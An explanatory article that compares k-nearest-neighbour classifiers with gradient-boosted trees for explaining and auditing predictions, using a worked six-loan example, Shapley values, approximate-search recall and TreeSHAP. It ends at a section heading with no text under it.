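# Explaining a prediction by its nearest neighbours, compared with explaining boosted trees

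## How the two kinds of model reach a prediction

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as spam or not spam, benign or malignant. In machine learning, a program works out the sorting rule from past cases whose categories people already know, so nobody has to write it by hand. Two long-established methods are the k-nearest-neighbour classifier and gradient-boosted decision trees.

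A k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) classifier finds the k past cases most similar to the new one, where k is a small number such as 3 or 5, and assigns the new case the most common category among them. Gradient-boosted decision trees, or boosted trees, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. Someone explaining a k-NN prediction can list the few past cases that produced it, but a boosted-tree prediction has no such list, and people disagree about how much that matters.

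The features of a case are the measured facts about it, and its label is its category. The training data are past cases whose features and labels are both known. Training is whatever computation turns those data into a model. Prediction is the computation that takes the features of a new, unlabelled case and returns a label.

This example illustrates both methods with six past loans from an invented lender. Each applicant has two features, income and years in the current job, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The label is the outcome of the loan. A new applicant has a 5 on both scales.

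| Applicant | Income | Years in job | Outcome | Distance from the new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | repaid | 1 |
| B | 5 | 7 | repaid | 2 |
| C | 8 | 5 | defaulted | 3 |
| D | 1 | 5 | defaulted | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | defaulted | 5 |
| F | 8 | 9 | repaid | 5 |

### Nearest neighbours

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers*, divide the method into two stages: find the neighbours, then settle the class from them. Finding them takes a distance function, a rule that turns two cases into one number saying how far apart they are. The usual choice is Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points:

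$$d(q, x_i) = \sqrt{\sum_{f} (q_f - x_{if})^2}$$

Here $q$ is the new case, $x_i$ is the i-th training case, and the sum runs over the features $f$. For applicant E the differences are 3 on income and 4 on years in job, so the distance is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. (Euclidean distance is one member of a larger family. Another, Manhattan distance, simply adds the differences up, which would put E at 7.)

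The second stage is a majority vote. If $N_k(q)$ stands for the k training cases closest to $q$, the predicted label is the one that occurs most often among them:

$$\hat{y}(q) = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i \in N_k(q)} 1(y_i = c)$$

The term $1(y_i = c)$ equals 1 when training case $i$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the neighbours with label $c$. With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C. Two of them repaid and one defaulted, so the prediction for the new applicant is "repaid".

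Training a k-NN model means storing the six cases. The computation happens only when a new case arrives, which is why Cunningham and Delany's tutorial classifies k-NN as "lazy learning". The plain version gets slower as the training data grow because each prediction requires measuring the distance from the new case to every stored case.

The choice of k can change the prediction. With k = 1, only A counts and the prediction is still "repaid". With k = 5, the default in *KNeighborsClassifier* from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, E and F tie for fifth place at distance 5. The vote is three to two for "defaulted" if E is counted and three to two for "repaid" if F is. The library's guide warns that when two cases tie for the last place and have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data.

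Cunningham and Delany describe one remedy, which is to weight each vote by the inverse of the distance. A and B then contribute 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 for "repaid", while C, D and E total only about 0.78, so the tie no longer affects the result here. The lender, however, uses the simpler rule of a plain majority vote with k = 3.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree passes a case through a series of yes-or-no tests on its features ("is income above 3?") until it arrives at an end point, or leaf, which holds a number. The smallest possible tree has one test and two leaves. Such a tree is a poor predictor by itself, and boosting is a way of getting a good predictor out of a large number of poor ones. The version in general use goes back to Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*. With squared error as the measure of how wrong a prediction is, the procedure runs as follows:

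1. Code the labels as numbers, here 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted, and give every case the same starting score, the mean of the labels.
2. For each training case, compute the residual: the label minus the current score.
3. Fit a small tree to the residuals, so that each leaf holds the mean residual of the training cases that fall into it.
4. Multiply the tree's output by a fraction, the learning rate, and add it to the score. Then go back to step 2.

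In symbols, the score after tree $m$ is

$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

where $h_m$ is the new tree and $\nu$ is the learning rate. The "gradient" in the name comes from a generalisation of step 2. Under squared error the residual happens to be the direction in which a case's score should move to bring the error down fastest, and for other measures of error Friedman's procedure computes that direction (the negative gradient) and fits the tree to it.

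For the six loans, the boosted model uses trees with a single split and a learning rate of 0.5. Three of the six applicants repaid, so the initial prediction for everyone is 0.5, and the residuals are +0.5 for A, B and F and −0.5 for C, D and E.

Where should the first tree split? Friedman's criterion rates a split by how far apart it pushes the two group means, with a bonus for groups of similar size:

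$$\frac{n_l\, n_r}{n_l + n_r}\,(\bar{r}_l - \bar{r}_r)^2$$

Here $n_l$ and $n_r$ are the numbers of cases on each side of the split, and $\bar{r}_l$ and $\bar{r}_r$ are their mean residuals. Splitting on years in job above 6 separates B and F (mean +0.5) from the other four (mean −0.25), so the criterion is (2 × 4 / 6) × 0.75² = 0.75. Splitting on income up to 3 separates D and E (mean −0.5) from the rest (mean +0.25), which also gives 0.75. No other split scores as high. In this example the lender broke the tie by choosing the split on years in job.

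The new applicant has 5 on that scale and falls in the leaf with value −0.25. Adding half of that, −0.125, lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.375. The second tree is fitted to the new residuals, and this time one split, income up to 3, is clearly the best. The new applicant is on the higher-income side, where the mean residual is 0.1875, so the score rises by half of that, 0.09375.

| Applicant | Label | First residual | Score after tree 1 | Second residual | Score after tree 2 |
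|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.5 | 0.375 | +0.625 | 0.46875 |
| B | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.84375 |
| C | 0 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.46875 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.1875 |
| E | 0 | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.1875 |
| F | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.84375 |
| New | ? | | 0.375 | | 0.46875 |

The final score is 0.5 − 0.125 + 0.09375 = 0.46875. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so the prediction is "defaulted", the opposite of what k-NN predicts from the same six loans.

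The disagreement itself means little, because two trees are far too few. The model still gets A wrong, who repaid, and a third tree built by the same rule would raise the new applicant to about 0.516, changing the prediction to "repaid". The order of the tied splits also affects the prediction. If the lender had taken the income split first and the split on years second, the new applicant would have finished at 0.53125, again "repaid". According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingClassifier*, the library shuffles the features before each search for a split, so when several splits are equally good, the chosen one can change between runs on identical data unless the user fixes the random seed.

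Real boosted models differ from this one in two ways, the first of which is the measure of error. This model uses squared error to keep the arithmetic short. For classification, scikit-learn's *Ensembles* guide describes log-loss as the normal choice. With log-loss, the loop is the same, but the score starts from the log-odds of the two classes instead of the mean label, and a further function converts the final sum into a probability between 0 and 1.

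The other is size. In one of Friedman's simulations, with 5,000 training cases and 11 leaves per tree, boosting at full steps (a learning rate of 1) did best after 15 trees, where its average error was 0.48 of what the best constant guess would give. A learning rate of 0.125 lowered this to 0.32 but took 146 trees, and a rate of 0.06 took 326 trees to reach the same error. Friedman admitted that it wasn't clear why smaller steps helped, but the improvement is why boosted models can have hundreds of trees. Even at scikit-learn's defaults of 100 trees with up to three tests in a row, one prediction can involve 300 tests.

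### Kinds of explanation

A reader can see everything in the lender's two trees at once but can't do the same with 300 tests, so somebody has to decide what sort of summary would count as an explanation. There are three main kinds of summary.

An explanation by example refers to training cases. For the k-NN prediction, the explanation would be that the new applicant resembles A and B, who repaid, more than C, who didn't.

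A feature attribution gives each input feature a share of the prediction. This is easy in the boosted example because each tree tests only one feature. The prediction starts at 0.5, years in job subtracts 0.125, and income adds 0.09375. Dividing the prediction among features is harder when each tree tests several of them. Friedman called boosted trees interpretable from the start, but the tools he offered in support show how predictions depend on the features, not on past cases.

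A counterfactual explanation gives a smallest change to the input that would change the predicted label. For the boosted model, the new applicant would need more than 6 years in the job, so 7 in whole years, and the score would then be 0.84375. More income wouldn't help, because the applicant already passes the model's only test on income.

The categories overlap somewhat. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) surveys explanations built from real training cases and includes some counterfactuals among them. Such a counterfactual is the closest training case to which the model gives a different label, rather than an invented input. Here that is B, at (5,7), which happens to be the same point as the whole-number change just described. The survey also covers influential instances, the training cases with the greatest effect on the fitted model, which need not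 resemble the new case.

A post-hoc explanation is computed after the prediction, by a method other than the model's own computation. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model computed. Listing A, B and C is faithful to the k-NN prediction, because the vote consisted only of those three labels. One could attach the same list to the boosted prediction, and Poché and colleagues describe a line of work that pairs a k-NN search with another model in this way. But the list would then be post-hoc, and rather awkward here because it would support a prediction of "defaulted" with two neighbours who repaid. Poché and colleagues warn of a closely related confusion, which arises when the model's prediction for a neighbour differs from its prediction for the new case, as it does for B.

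### What an audit trail is for

An explanation is for someone who wants to understand a decision. An audit trail is a stored record that lets other people establish later how the decision was made, and those people may be hostile or may read it years afterwards. For k-NN, the natural candidate for an audit trail is a neighbour log, which records the training cases, distances and votes that produced one prediction.

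One use of such a record is to replay the decision by running the same input through the same model and checking that the answer is the same. For the lender's k-NN classifier, this requires the six cases, the distance function, the value of k and a rule for ties. For the boosted model, it requires the starting mean, the learning rate and the two trees, which are easy to save. Rebuilding the boosted model from the raw data is harder, as the tied first split showed. An auditor who had the six loans but didn't know which split the lender chose could follow the procedure exactly and get a different answer, "repaid".

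The applicant uses the explanation differently, to contest the decision. The lender may have the wrong income on file, or the applicant may think C is an unfair comparison because C's income is much higher. To raise either objection, the applicant needs a specific detail to dispute.

The two models also respond differently when the lender corrects a label. Suppose the lender learns that B's loan actually went bad. Under k-NN, the lender changes one label, and the vote on the new applicant immediately becomes two to one for "defaulted". In the boosted model, the old label has already shaped the leaf values, and it keeps affecting every score until somebody refits the trees.

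There are roughly four views on how much this matters. Some hold that nearest neighbours are the better choice for anyone who must keep an audit trail, because the neighbour log records the computation itself. Defenders of boosted trees reply that a rejected applicant wants to hear about income and years in the job, not about three past applicants, and that boosted trees are more accurate. Others think the contrast is exaggerated, since one can rewrite a boosted prediction as a weighted sum of training labels and so trace it to past cases too. Still others doubt that a list of neighbours explains much for either model, because it doesn't show why those cases should count as similar.

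## The case for nearest neighbours: the log records the computation itself

The argument for nearest neighbours comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI research in which programs solve new problems by finding similar past ones and reusing their solutions. A k-NN classifier is about the simplest program of this kind. Its defenders argue that past cases are good evidence for a decision. They also argue that the list of neighbours accurately records how the program reached its answer, which matters more for an audit trail.

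### Real cases as evidence

In *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, Nugent and Cunningham (2005) compared explanations based on past cases with those based on rules. They saw the great strength of cases as being that they really happened. An applicant can doubt a rule such as "people with incomes above 3 repay their loans" but can hardly dispute that applicant A repaid. Nugent and Cunningham quote David Leake, who wrote in 1996 that the results of case-based systems are "based on actual prior cases that can be presented to the user".

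They also argued that cases avoid a trade-off between interpretability (how easy an explanation is to read) and fidelity (how closely it matches the model), because a past case looks the same however complicated the problem is. At the time, researchers often explained a complicated model by training a simple one, such as a small decision tree, to imitate it. A closer imitation usually needs a bigger tree, which is harder to read. Nugent and Cunningham cite an experiment by Pedro Domingos in which the imitation kept only 60% of the improvement from combining several models.

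This is only half convincing for the system they built, because the model it explains is a neural network. Their program makes small changes to the input, records how the network's prediction changes, and uses the results to weight the features in a search for a similar training case. In one example, the network predicted a blood-alcohol level of 26 for a 79 kg man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The program justified this with the case of a 70 kg man who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a level of 21. This explanation is easy to read and cites a real case, but it is post-hoc because the network didn't retrieve that case to compute its prediction.

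k-NN doesn't have this gap, because it computed the prediction from the votes of A, B and C. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for why that matters. Rudin writes that interpretable models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". A separate explanation can't match a black-box model on every input, because then people could use the explanation instead of the model. It must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the reader doesn't know which.

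An explanation can predict a model's output well and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race except through features correlated with it, such as age and criminal history. An auditor investigating discrimination would need to know which is true, and couldn't find out from a model that only imitates the scores, however well it does so.

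Rudin describes case-based reasoning as one form of interpretable model and lists boosted decision trees among the more complex classifiers. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019) builds new methods on k-NN, on the principle that models "should be innately interpretable".

Rudin's argument is aimed at separate explanation models, though, and doesn't rule out a faithful record of a boosted prediction. The lender could log the leaf that the new applicant reached in each tree, and the leaf values would add up to exactly the right score. Unlike a neighbour log, which records the past case behind each vote, this log would leave out the past cases behind each leaf value. For example, the first tree contributed −0.25, which is the mean residual of A, C, D and E, but the log would contain only the number.

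Researchers in case-based reasoning have doubts about showing neighbours to users. Nugent and Cunningham concede that a similarity measure can hide a lot of expert knowledge that the user doesn't share. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) reports that simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and recommends choosing cases for how useful they are as explanations. This is reasonable advice for a conversation with an applicant, but it would ruin an audit trail, because a log in which somebody has swapped C for a more persuasive case no longer records the vote.

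### What a log entry contains

A useful entry needs considerably more than three names. Here is one for the new applicant:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input as scored | Income 5, years in job 5 |
| Voting cases | A, repaid, distance 1; B, repaid, distance 2; C, defaulted, distance 3 |
| Next case in line | D, defaulted, distance 4 |
| k | 3 |
| Voting rule | Plain majority, one vote per case |
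| Tie rule | At equal distances, the earlier identifier comes first |
| Result | 2 votes for "repaid", 1 for "defaulted"; prediction "repaid" |
| Data version | Loans, version 1 (six cases) |
| Preprocessing version | Scaling, version 1 (both features from 0 to 10) |
| Distance version | Euclidean, version 1 (both features count equally) |
| Search index version | None; the program measured all six distances |

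The logged input has to be the one the model scored. The applicant's form might give income in pounds and a start date, and if the lender later changes how it converts these to the 0–10 scales, distances recalculated from the form will no longer match the old ones.

The entry also needs to store copies of the labels. Suppose the lender learns a year later that B's loan went bad and corrects B's record. If the entry contained only a pointer to that record, an auditor would find one repaid loan and two defaults next to the result "repaid", and could not tell a later correction from a faulty vote.

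Breaking ties by identifier is a common convention in research on search. *Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search with Recall Guarantees Using Graph Spanners* (2026), for example, defines the correct set of neighbours by ranking records by distance and then by ID. Unlike breaking ties by the order of the training data, this gives the same answer if somebody re-sorts the file. The vote needs no tie-breaking rule here because there are two labels and k is odd.

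An auditor can check the vote from the entry alone, but checking that A, B and C were the nearest cases takes the full data. The program could have overlooked a seventh applicant at distance 2.5, and the entry would not show it. The auditor has to take the data version named in the entry, measure every distance again, and confirm that only A and B are closer than C. So the log fully records the vote, but it records the search only if the lender also keeps the data.

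### Testing a decision

An auditor who has the log entry and the data version can work out what the prediction would have been if the data had been different. If somebody alleges that A's outcome was recorded wrongly, the auditor changes the label and recounts the votes. If A should never have been in the data, perhaps because that loan was a different product, the auditor replaces A with the next nearest case and recounts.

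| Change | Voting cases | Votes (repaid–defaulted) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 2–1 | Repaid |
| Relabel A as defaulted | A, B, C | 1–2 | Defaulted |
| Delete A | B, C, D | 1–2 | Defaulted |
| Delete C | A, B, D | 2–1 | Repaid |
| Delete A and C | B, D, E | 1–2 | Defaulted |
| Delete A and C, with F before E | B, D, F | 2–1 | Repaid |
| Set k to 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 2–3 | Defaulted |
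| Set k to 5, with F before E | A, B, C, D, F | 3–2 | Repaid |

Testing a relabelling requires only the three voting cases. Deleting A brings in D, whose default changes the prediction, so a log of only the k nearest cases wouldn't be enough to test the deletion. Deleting C also brings in D, but both defaulted, so the count stays the same. In general, testing the removal of any m cases requires a log of the k + m nearest cases, plus any others that tie with the last of these. Here that means four cases for one deletion and all six for two, because E and F are both at distance 5.

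The bottom four rows show why the entry should include the tie rule. The outcome depends on how the tie between E and F is broken, both with k = 5 and when the auditor deletes A and C.

The auditor can also use distance to dismiss irrelevant complaints. The last voting case in this example is at distance 3, and relabelling or adding a case farther away can't change this prediction. If the lender finds out that it mislabelled E, the auditor can tell immediately that the new applicant's decision stands. With the boosted model, the lender would have to refit the trees to find out.

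Corrections to the applicant's own details are harder to test. If the true income was 1 instead of 5, every distance changes. The nearest cases are then D at 0, A at 3 and E at about 4.1, and the prediction becomes "defaulted". E doesn't appear in the log entry, so testing such a correction requires a new search of the stored data.

### Exact values for every training case

Deletion tests have an odd feature. Removing C makes no difference, which might suggest that C is unimportant, but the only reason is that D happens to be next in line with the same label. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group among its members, avoids this dependence on one particular replacement. It averages the effect of adding a case over all possible subsets of the other cases:

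$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $N$ is the number of cases in it, and $v(S)$ measures how well a model trained only on the subset $S$ performs. The binomial coefficient gives each size of subset the same total weight. For most models, the formula is slow to compute because the model must be retrained on each of the $2^N$ subsets. Six loans have 64 subsets, and a hundred have more than $10^{30}$.

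For k-NN, Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found a way to get all $N$ values exactly by sorting. They take $v(S)$ to be the number of votes for the correct label $t$ among the k nearest cases in $S$, divided by k. With the cases numbered from nearest to farthest, and at least k of them, the values follow from a recursion that starts at the far end:

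$$s_N = \frac{1(y_N = t)}{N}$$

$$s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{1(y_i = t) - 1(y_{i+1} = t)}{k} \cdot \frac{\min(k, i)}{i}$$

The proof compares cases i and i + 1, which are adjacent in the ranking. Replacing case i + 1 with case i in a subset changes the vote share only if their labels differ and the subset contains fewer than k closer cases, and the change is then 1/k. Under the Shapley weighting, a subset is equally likely to contain any number of the i − 1 closer cases, from none to all, so the chance that it contains fewer than k is min(k, i)/i. Once the distances are known, the main remaining work for each new case is sorting them, which takes time that grows as $N \log N$.

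The new applicant's correct label is still unknown, but one can set $t$ to "repaid" and measure how much each past loan supports that label. F is last in the ranking and repaid, so its value is 1/6. E defaulted, so its value is 1/6 − (1/3)(3/5) = −1/30. D and C also defaulted, so they have the same value as E. B repaid, which adds 1/3 and gives 0.3. A also repaid, so its value is 0.3 too. The six values add up to 2/3, the share of the vote that went to "repaid".

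| Applicant | Voted? | Value, Jia and colleagues' measure | Value, corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| B | Yes | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| C | Yes | −0.033 | −0.200 |
| D | No | −0.033 | −0.200 |
| E | No | −0.033 | −0.200 |
| F | No | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The last column uses a correction from Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*. Under the original measure, a subset containing only A scores 1/3, although a classifier with only that case would give its entire vote to "repaid". Wang and Jia divide by the number of cases that actually vote, and they score the empty subset as a random guess, which is 1/2 for two labels. Defaulted loans now count for more because they dilute the vote in small subsets. The corrected values take no more computation, and they were better at finding mislabelled data on most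 of the datasets Wang and Jia tried. To their knowledge, k-NN is the only commonly used model that allows exact Shapley values of training data to be computed efficiently.

That is an advantage for anyone who wants to rank training cases, but these values can't replace the log, which records the cases that decided this prediction. The values measure how useful a case would be across hypothetical versions of the training data. F gets 0.167 even though it didn't vote, because it would have been among the three nearest in many smaller datasets. C and D have the same value, although only C voted.

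However, the log can contain the data needed to compute these values. Jia and colleagues proved that the nearest max(k, 1/ε) cases are enough to estimate every value to within ε. With k = 3, a log of the ten nearest cases would therefore give every value to within 0.1.

Votes weighted by distance are much harder to handle. Jia and colleagues' exact method for them takes on the order of $N^k$ steps, which is about $10^{15}$ for a thousand cases and k = 5. Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024), in *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, reduced this to roughly $N^2$ by rounding the weights to a fixed set of levels and scoring only whether the final label is right. Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, removed another factor of $N$ and extended exact calculation to weighted vote shares and to predictions of numbers.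 Their algorithm took 8.5 seconds per query on 100,000 synthetic cases with k = 5. (There is also work on the Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights all subsets equally, in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026).)

Exactness matters here because the usual alternative is random sampling. Lyu and Peng ran a sampling method for as long as their exact one took and compared the rankings on 10 validation cases. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.93 with 150 training cases but 0.34 with 100,000. Two runs of the sampling method also disagreed about many of the cases in the top tenth, which would be awkward to defend in a dispute.

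### When the search misses a neighbour

The program described so far measures the distance to every stored case. *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* reports that people largely abandoned k-NN as datasets grew because finding the neighbours took too long. Large systems now save time with approximate search, which checks only some of the stored cases. Critics can fairly object that the neighbour log then loses its main advantage, because the cases in it may not be the nearest ones.

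A widely used method is the hierarchical navigable small world graph, or HNSW, from *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016). An HNSW index links each stored case to a limited number of others, most of them nearby. Its bottom layer contains every case, and each layer above contains a smaller random sample of the one below. The search, as described in *Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026), starts at a fixed case in the top layer, moves to linked cases that are closer to the query, and drops down a layer when no linked case is closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a short list of the nearest cases found so far, follows their links, and returns the k nearest on the list. The length of that list is the beam width.

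This can fail even with the six loans. Suppose the links in the bottom layer form a single chain, E–D–A–C–F–B, and the search arrives at D with a beam width of 3.

1. From D, the search finds A at distance 1 and E at distance 5. The list is A, D, E.
2. From A, it finds C at distance 3, which pushes E off the list. The list is A, C, D.
3. From C, it finds F at distance 5. This is worse than everything on the full list, so the search drops F.
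4. No promising case remains, and the search stops.

B, at distance 2, is the second-nearest case, but the search could reach it only through F. The search returns A, C and D, the vote is two to one for "defaulted", and the applicant is refused the loan. A beam width of 5 would have kept F on the list and found B. Six cases don't need an index, and a sensible one would link A to B, but larger indexes can have gaps of this kind. According to *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026), building an exact graph would take too many distance calculations, so these indexes use an approximate one, limit the number of links per case, and remove some short links in favour of variety. Such methods do not guarantee accuracy.

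The standard measure of accuracy is recall, the fraction of the true k nearest cases that the search returned:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|\text{returned} \cap \text{true}|}{k}$$

Here it is 2/3. The log of this search would still be faithful, in the sense that A, C and D did cast the votes that produced "defaulted", but it couldn't support the claim that these were the three most similar past applicants. The log would also look normal. *Exact and Deterministic Patch Descriptor Retrieval via Hierarchical Normalization* (2026) calls such misses "silent errors".

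In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tested three types of index, including HNSW, after tuning each to an average recall of 0.99. With k = 10, 5.8–7.3% of queries still missed at least one true neighbour. With k = 100, 5.0–19.2% of queries had recall below 0.99. The share below 0.99 rose to 51.4–99.6% when the real queries were of a different kind from the data used for tuning, such as text searches of an image collection.

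A missed neighbour doesn't always change a vote, because the replacement may have the same label. Loh and Lee's closest test of this compared the five most common tags among the exact and approximate results, and the two lists differed for up to 27% of queries. A five-item list changes more easily than a single majority label, so the rate for an ordinary k-NN vote would probably be lower, but still too high to ignore when somebody may challenge the decision.

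The objection is weaker for a lender than for a search engine. With a million past loans and 20 features, an exact search takes about 20 million subtractions, which an ordinary computer does in well under a second. For larger collections, Loh and Lee built an index that lets the operator set a recall target and a maximum probability that any single query will miss it. The index took about 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW and, on batches of queries, was 26 times faster than a full scan.

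### Replaying an approximate search

If the lender uses an approximate index, the log has to record exactly which index it used. Avramov and colleagues point out that a different index over the same data can return different results, and that HNSW has no shortcut for checking an answer. The auditor therefore has to run the whole search again, which requires the stored cases, the links, the starting point, the beam width and the software version.

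Instead of saving the index, the lender could save the information needed to rebuild it. This must include the build settings, the random seed that assigns cases to layers, and the order in which cases were inserted, because an HNSW program adds cases one at a time and links each to those already present.

Rebuilding an index from the same data seems to reproduce its results under controlled conditions. In *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025) used FAISS, a popular search library, to build several types of index five times each from identical data. They fixed the random seeds and the number of processor threads, and every run returned the same results in the same order, including with HNSW.

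Changes to the data had a much larger effect. Wang, Tallent and colleagues added about 1,980 documents to an index of about 7,920 and repeated 100 searches. On average, roughly 20% of the original top 50 results dropped out, and the rest kept their order. Most of this change probably came from the new documents rather than the approximate index. They made up a fifth of the enlarged collection, so one would expect them to take about a fifth of the places in an exact search too. Any k-NN log therefore needs to include the data version.

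They also found that embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the documents, shifted slightly when a neural network produced them at a different numerical precision. Going from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers moved a document by a distance of about 0.0006. Even a shift this small could reverse the order of two neighbours that are almost tied, so the log should record the precision as well.

Avramov and colleagues offer a way for a search operator to let others check a search without revealing the index. The operator first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the index. For each query, the operator produces a cryptographic proof that the result is what an HNSW search of that index returns. On a standard collection of a million items, a proof took 0.8 seconds to make and 40 milliseconds to check. At 100 million items, it took 2 seconds to make.

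The proof covers only the search and does not show whether the index is good. A lender could commit to the chain in which B is reachable only through F, and the proof that A, C and D are the correct output would still be valid. To discover that B is missing, somebody has to compare the new applicant with all the stored cases or use a search method with a guarantee.

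## The case for boosted trees: feature reasons and higher accuracy

Defenders of boosted trees first point out that a rejected applicant is most likely to ask what counted against them. From a neighbour log, the applicant would learn only that the lender compared them with A, B and C, and would have to guess what mattered about those three. Applicants can check a reason stated in terms of their income or time in their job, because they already know those facts.

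In the running example, the boosted model refuses the new applicant because years in job subtracts 0.125 from the score and income adds only 0.09375. The lender can therefore tell the applicant that their short time in the job counted against them and slightly outweighed their income. Some laws require lenders to give roughly this kind of reason.

Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2019) wanted explanations to cover both why the model chose a class and what would have changed its choice (*Explaining Predictions from Tree-based Boosting Ensembles*). The attribution covers only the first. Cancelling the 0.125 penalty would bring the applicant to 0.59375, but passing the test on years would bring them to 0.84375, because they would also gain the bonus on the other side of the split. The lender therefore needs to work out the counterfactual separately. In a random forest, where each tree votes for a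 class, one can look for small changes to the input that flip a single tree's vote and try each change on the whole forest. This is harder with boosted trees, because each tree outputs a correction instead of a vote, and Lucic and colleagues were still working on it.

### Sharing a score among features

Each of the lender's two trees tests one feature. When a tree tests several features, the credit each gets depends on the order in which one considers them.

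Suppose the lender instead fits a single tree with two tests directly to the labels. The first test is whether income is above 3. D and E fail it and get a score of 0. The others go on to a second test, whether years in job is above 6. B and F pass and get 1, while A and C fail and get 0.5, the average of their labels. The new applicant also gets 0.5, which equals the average label over all six loans. The contributions of income and years must therefore cancel out, but the score doesn't show how large each one is.

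If we take income first, the expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the average for the four applicants with incomes above 3. Years then lowers it to 0.5, so income gets +0.25 and years gets −0.25. If we take years first, the expected score falls from 0.5 to 0.333, and income then raises it by 0.167.

Shapley values, which the previous section used to share credit among training cases, settle this by averaging over all the orders. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, apply them to features. If $e(S)$ is the score one would expect knowing only the features in $S$, the value of feature $i$ is

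$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\pi} \big( e(B_\pi \cup \{i\}) - e(B_\pi) \big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, the sum runs over all $M!$ orders $\pi$, and $B_\pi$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$. Income gets (0.25 + 0.167)/2, or about +0.208, and years gets −0.208.

These are known as SHAP values, and they have three properties. The values add up to the difference between the model's score and the average score. If the model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are known, that feature's value can't go down. A feature that never changes the expected score gets a value of zero. Lundberg and colleagues cite a theorem that, for a given way of computing $e(S)$, no other method has all three properties.

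There are two common ways to compute $e(S)$ for trees. The path-dependent version, the default in Lundberg and colleagues' software, uses the training counts stored in the tree. When it reaches a test on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that went that way. The other version, which people usually call interventional, fills in the unknown features from a set of background cases and averages the resulting scores. Using the six loans as background, the two versions give different answers for the two-test tree:

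| | Path-dependent | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expected score, income known | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Expected score, years known | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Expected score, both known | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Attribution to income | +0.208 | +0.167 |
| Attribution to years | −0.208 | −0.167 |

The difference comes from the second row. The path-dependent version uses the proportion of applicants with incomes above 3 who have more than 6 years in the job, which is two in four. The interventional version ignores the link between income and years and uses the proportion among all six applicants, which is two in six.

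For the lender's actual two-tree model, both versions give −0.125 and +0.09375. Neither tree combines features, and each tree's output averages zero over the six loans, so the starting point stays at 0.5.

(With log-loss, boosted trees add up log-odds, so the path-dependent values are shares of the log-odds, which many applicants would find hard to interpret. Lundberg and colleagues designed their interventional version partly to explain quantities that the trees don't output directly, such as the model's error.)

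### Why it is fast for trees

Computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, and the obvious method requires an expected score for every subset of features. Lundberg and colleagues' kidney disease dataset has 333 features and therefore about $10^{100}$ subsets.

Their algorithm, TreeSHAP, avoids this because a leaf's value depends only on the features tested on the way to it. The algorithm goes down each tree once, tracking what share of all possible subsets would reach each node. It tallies each subset size separately because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. At a leaf, it compares the weight of the subsets that include a feature with the weight of those that don't, and multiplies the difference by the leaf's value. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are the sums of the values for each tree, so the algorithm can process the trees one at a time.

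With $T$ trees, at most $L$ leaves per tree and at most $D$ tests in a row, the fast algorithm takes time on the order of $TLD^2$. The obvious method takes time on the order of $TLM2^M$, where $M$ is the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues checked the fast algorithm against the obvious method on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

They estimated that sampling, an alternative, would take almost two days of processor time to produce reasonably stable values for the kidney data. Sampled values also vary from run to run, as do sampled values for training cases, while TreeSHAP gives an auditor the same numbers every time.

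### Logging the paths instead

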